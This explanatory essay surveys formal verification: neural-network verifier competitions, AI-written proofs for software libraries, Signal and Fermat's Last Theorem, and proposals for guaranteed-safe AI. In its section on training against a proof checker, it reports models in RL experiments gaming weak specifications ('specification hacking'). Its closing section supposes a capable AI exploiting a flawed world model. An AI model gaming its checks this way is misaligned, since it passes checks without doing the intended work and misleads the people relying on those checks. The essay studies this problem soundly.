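| Keeping a control system stable | 275 | 6 | 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| Classifying images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| Classifying CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| Classifying large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |

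Verifying an image classifier typically means taking one picture and determining whether any change within a small limit per pixel can alter its label. A proof that the label can't change covers every change within that limit, which is far more than testing could, but only for that picture. It doesn't show that the classifier labels other pictures correctly.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The best tool on each set of problems gets 100 points for that set, so the final ranking compares tools with one another and doesn't measure what share of the problems they solved. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounding lines with case splitting. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, learns from contradictions as a SAT solver does. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote the second-place tool, Vibecheck, over two months under the direction of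 two researchers at Stony Brook University.

The rules also had to deal with rounding. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas a real network rounds after every operation, so a proof about the mathematical network may not hold for the program that runs it. Near the edge of a specification, a tool may prove that no violation exists while the running network produces one. In 2026 the organisers checked counterexamples on a fixed version of the software with no tolerance. They gave points for near misses but did not use them to overrule another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible but does not settle which answer is right.

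### Proving that a program can't crash

People or machines can reason about the structure of ordinary software, even though it has no slopes to bound. Consider a loop that reads a list of n entries, numbered from 0 to n − 1. A counter i starts at 0, and while i < n, each pass reads entry i and then adds 1 to i. To prove that the loop never reads outside the list, we show that i always lies between 0 and n. This is true at the start. If it is true before a pass, the check i < n ensures that entry i exists, and adding 1 leaves i no larger than n. The claim therefore holds after every pass, for lists of every length.

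If the programmer had written i ≤ n by mistake, the argument would fail at i = n, where the loop reads one entry too many. A failed proof attempt can therefore show where a bug is. *Formal verification* consists of arguments like this one, written so that a small program called a *proof checker* can confirm each step.

Such arguments used to take an enormous amount of work. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

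In October 2026 Anthropic and a company called Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years. The work started from a large collection of *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed random data to a library and check for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the system converted these tests into formal specifications. Each specification requires the program to survive every input of up to 64 megabytes, rather than only the random inputs a test tries. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The proofs run to about 180 million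 lines.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs each exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. They do not cover parts of a library that the test programs never call. They also generally do not show that a library computes the right answer, since a decoder that turned every picture black could still satisfy a no-crash specification. The proof for seL4 covered what the kernel does, which is a much stronger property, so the effort the two projects took is not directly comparable.

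Proofs of stronger properties are also becoming feasible. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to verify the reference implementation of Signal, a protocol for encrypted messaging. They proved, for instance, that the protocol keeps its opening exchange of keys secret and that a later theft of keys doesn't expose earlier messages. The proofs, about 6.5 million lines of Lean, apply to the unmodified machine code. They depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust.

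### How machines find proofs

Searching for a proof is tractable because a proof can be divided into *lemmas*, smaller statements that together imply the result. Without this division, the search would seem hopeless, because the checker only accepts or rejects a proof, and almost no string of symbols is a proof.

Suppose a theorem needs twenty lemmas, and a model proves each one in a tenth of its attempts. A single attempt at the whole proof succeeds once in 10²⁰ times. If the checker confirms each lemma separately, the search gets feedback on partial progress, and about 200 attempts at individual lemmas are enough.

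Proof assistants give particularly useful signs of partial progress. A user can leave the proof of a lemma blank, and the checker will still confirm that the lemmas, if true, imply the theorem. The user can therefore check a plan before filling it in, and always has an exact list of what remains to be proved. Proved lemmas are a more reliable sign of progress than the number of tests a program passes, because a proved lemma stays proved. It may still be useless if the plan includes another lemma that is false.

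Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude did not have to search for the main argument, which mathematicians had already found, but it did have to supply a great deal of detail that human readers take for granted.

The second ingredient is a language model that proposes likely steps and lemmas. Its mistakes waste only computing time. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proof writing is one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects nonsense and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program, so people can examine it carefully, however long and unreadable the proofs become.

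In an earlier account, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert found that Claude Code could complete many complicated proof steps but still needed a human to act as project manager. Dividing a problem well was harder for it than solving the pieces. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that models have since taken over much of the project management too, at least where a published argument supplies the outline.

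Even so, not every true statement is easy to prove. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it ever stops. Some short theorems also have only very long proofs. Useful software tends to be easier to prove correct because its programmers usually had a reason to think it would work, and a proof can often follow that reason.

### Training against a proof checker

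A proof checker can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used GRPO and variants of it to train open-source models to write programs in Dafny, a language in which the programmer states what a program must do and an automatic prover checks that it does. The share of the reward that the models earned rose from 2.2% to 58.1%.

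Much of this gain was illusory because the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Tan calls this *specification hacking*. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The prover is right to accept that program, since the error is in the specification, which should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

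Tan then removed the tasks with weak or incomplete specifications and let the models revise their programs after seeing the prover's messages. On the remaining tasks, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This gain is smaller than the first, but it is much better evidence that the models learned to write verified programs.

A second set of experiments, this time in Lean, left the model unchanged and improved the search around it. The system split each task into subgoals, worked on them separately, and used the checker's error messages to repair failed attempts. On a pilot set of problems, the success rate was 69.2%, compared with 46.2% when the same model was asked to repair its whole answer directly. On a larger set, the system solved 7 of 42 tasks it had previously failed to solve. Results remained weak on tasks from a real cryptography library, where a proof depends on many other parts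 of the project.

### What a proof leaves out

Specification hacking has a new cause, but the problem is old. Daniels and Tudor list aircraft accidents in which the software met its requirements. An Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 after its ground spoilers and reverse thrust deployed late, because the requirements allowed them to deploy only when both main landing-gear struts registered weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software pushed the nose down when a single sensor failed, as its requirements specified. Proving that the software met those requirements would not have prevented any of these accidents.

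Writing a correct specification can take a lot of work even in pure mathematics, where there is no physical system to describe. Tan notes that a team of expert mathematicians spent a month translating just the statement of a key theorem from one research result into Lean. As proofs become easier to produce, writing specifications makes up more of the total effort. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions.

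An engineer at Anthropic asked a Claude model to describe existing code in Lean and look for faults, which produced 16 sets of corrections. But a proof about the Lean description applies to the real code only if the two match. The proofs for the 123 libraries and for Signal avoid this gap by starting from compiled machine code, although they still need an accurate description of the processor. A worn memory cell that flips a bit can undo any of these guarantees, because each proof depends on the bit staying as it was.

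Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is enthusiastic about formal verification but is not reassured to hear that a system is "formally verified", because people use the term to mean very different things. Readers need to know which statement the proof establishes and what it assumes.

For AI systems, the most important properties often have no formal statement to prove. "Harmless", for example, has no agreed formal definition. The same explanation of how a poison works may help a nurse or a murderer, so whether a text is harmful depends on the reader and on what happens afterwards. One can make the term precise by defining an output as harmless if a second model classifies it as harmless. A proof would then show that the first model never produces an output that the second classifies as harmful. However, the proof would be wrong about actual harm wherever the second model's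 classifications are wrong, and nobody can currently carry out such a proof for large language models.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers nevertheless want safety guarantees for powerful AI systems to rest on proof. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposed an approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach needs a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

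The programme doesn't always require a proof about the AI itself. Suppose an AI directs a robot arm, and a simple controller cuts the power whenever someone comes within one metre. In the world model, the arm and anyone approaching it each move at no more than 2 metres per second, and the arm stops within a tenth of a second. The gap can shrink by at most 0.4 metres before the arm stops, so the moving arm never touches anyone, whatever the AI commands. Only the controller needs verification, and it may be a few hundred lines long.

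Critics doubt that this approach extends to the dangers people worry about most. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also in 2024, that proofs apply to mathematical models, and that we lack sufficiently accurate models of complex physical systems such as human bodies and societies. The proof in the robot example also assumes that its model is accurate. If the sensor misses a person in dark clothing, or somebody runs, the arm can hit them even though every step of the proof is correct. Measuring how well the sensor works requires statistical testing, which is again subject to the 3/n limit.

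Advocates can answer that engineers have always relied on imperfect models with safety margins, and that writing the assumptions down lets others challenge them. Proof also rules out whole classes of failure that testing would miss, such as the memory errors in the 123 libraries. These points strongly support verifying the software around an AI system, including the programs that limit which files it can open and which commands it can send, because much of what could go wrong in a computer can be described precisely.

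The case is weaker for effects that pass through people, such as persuasion or advice, because they have no equivalent of the one-metre limit. It also weakens as the AI gets better at searching. The models in Tan's experiments were rewarded only for passing the check, and they found places where the specification differed from what its designers wanted. An ordinary program doesn't look for such places. A more capable system that plans with a flawed world model could find an action that is safe in the model but harmful outside it.
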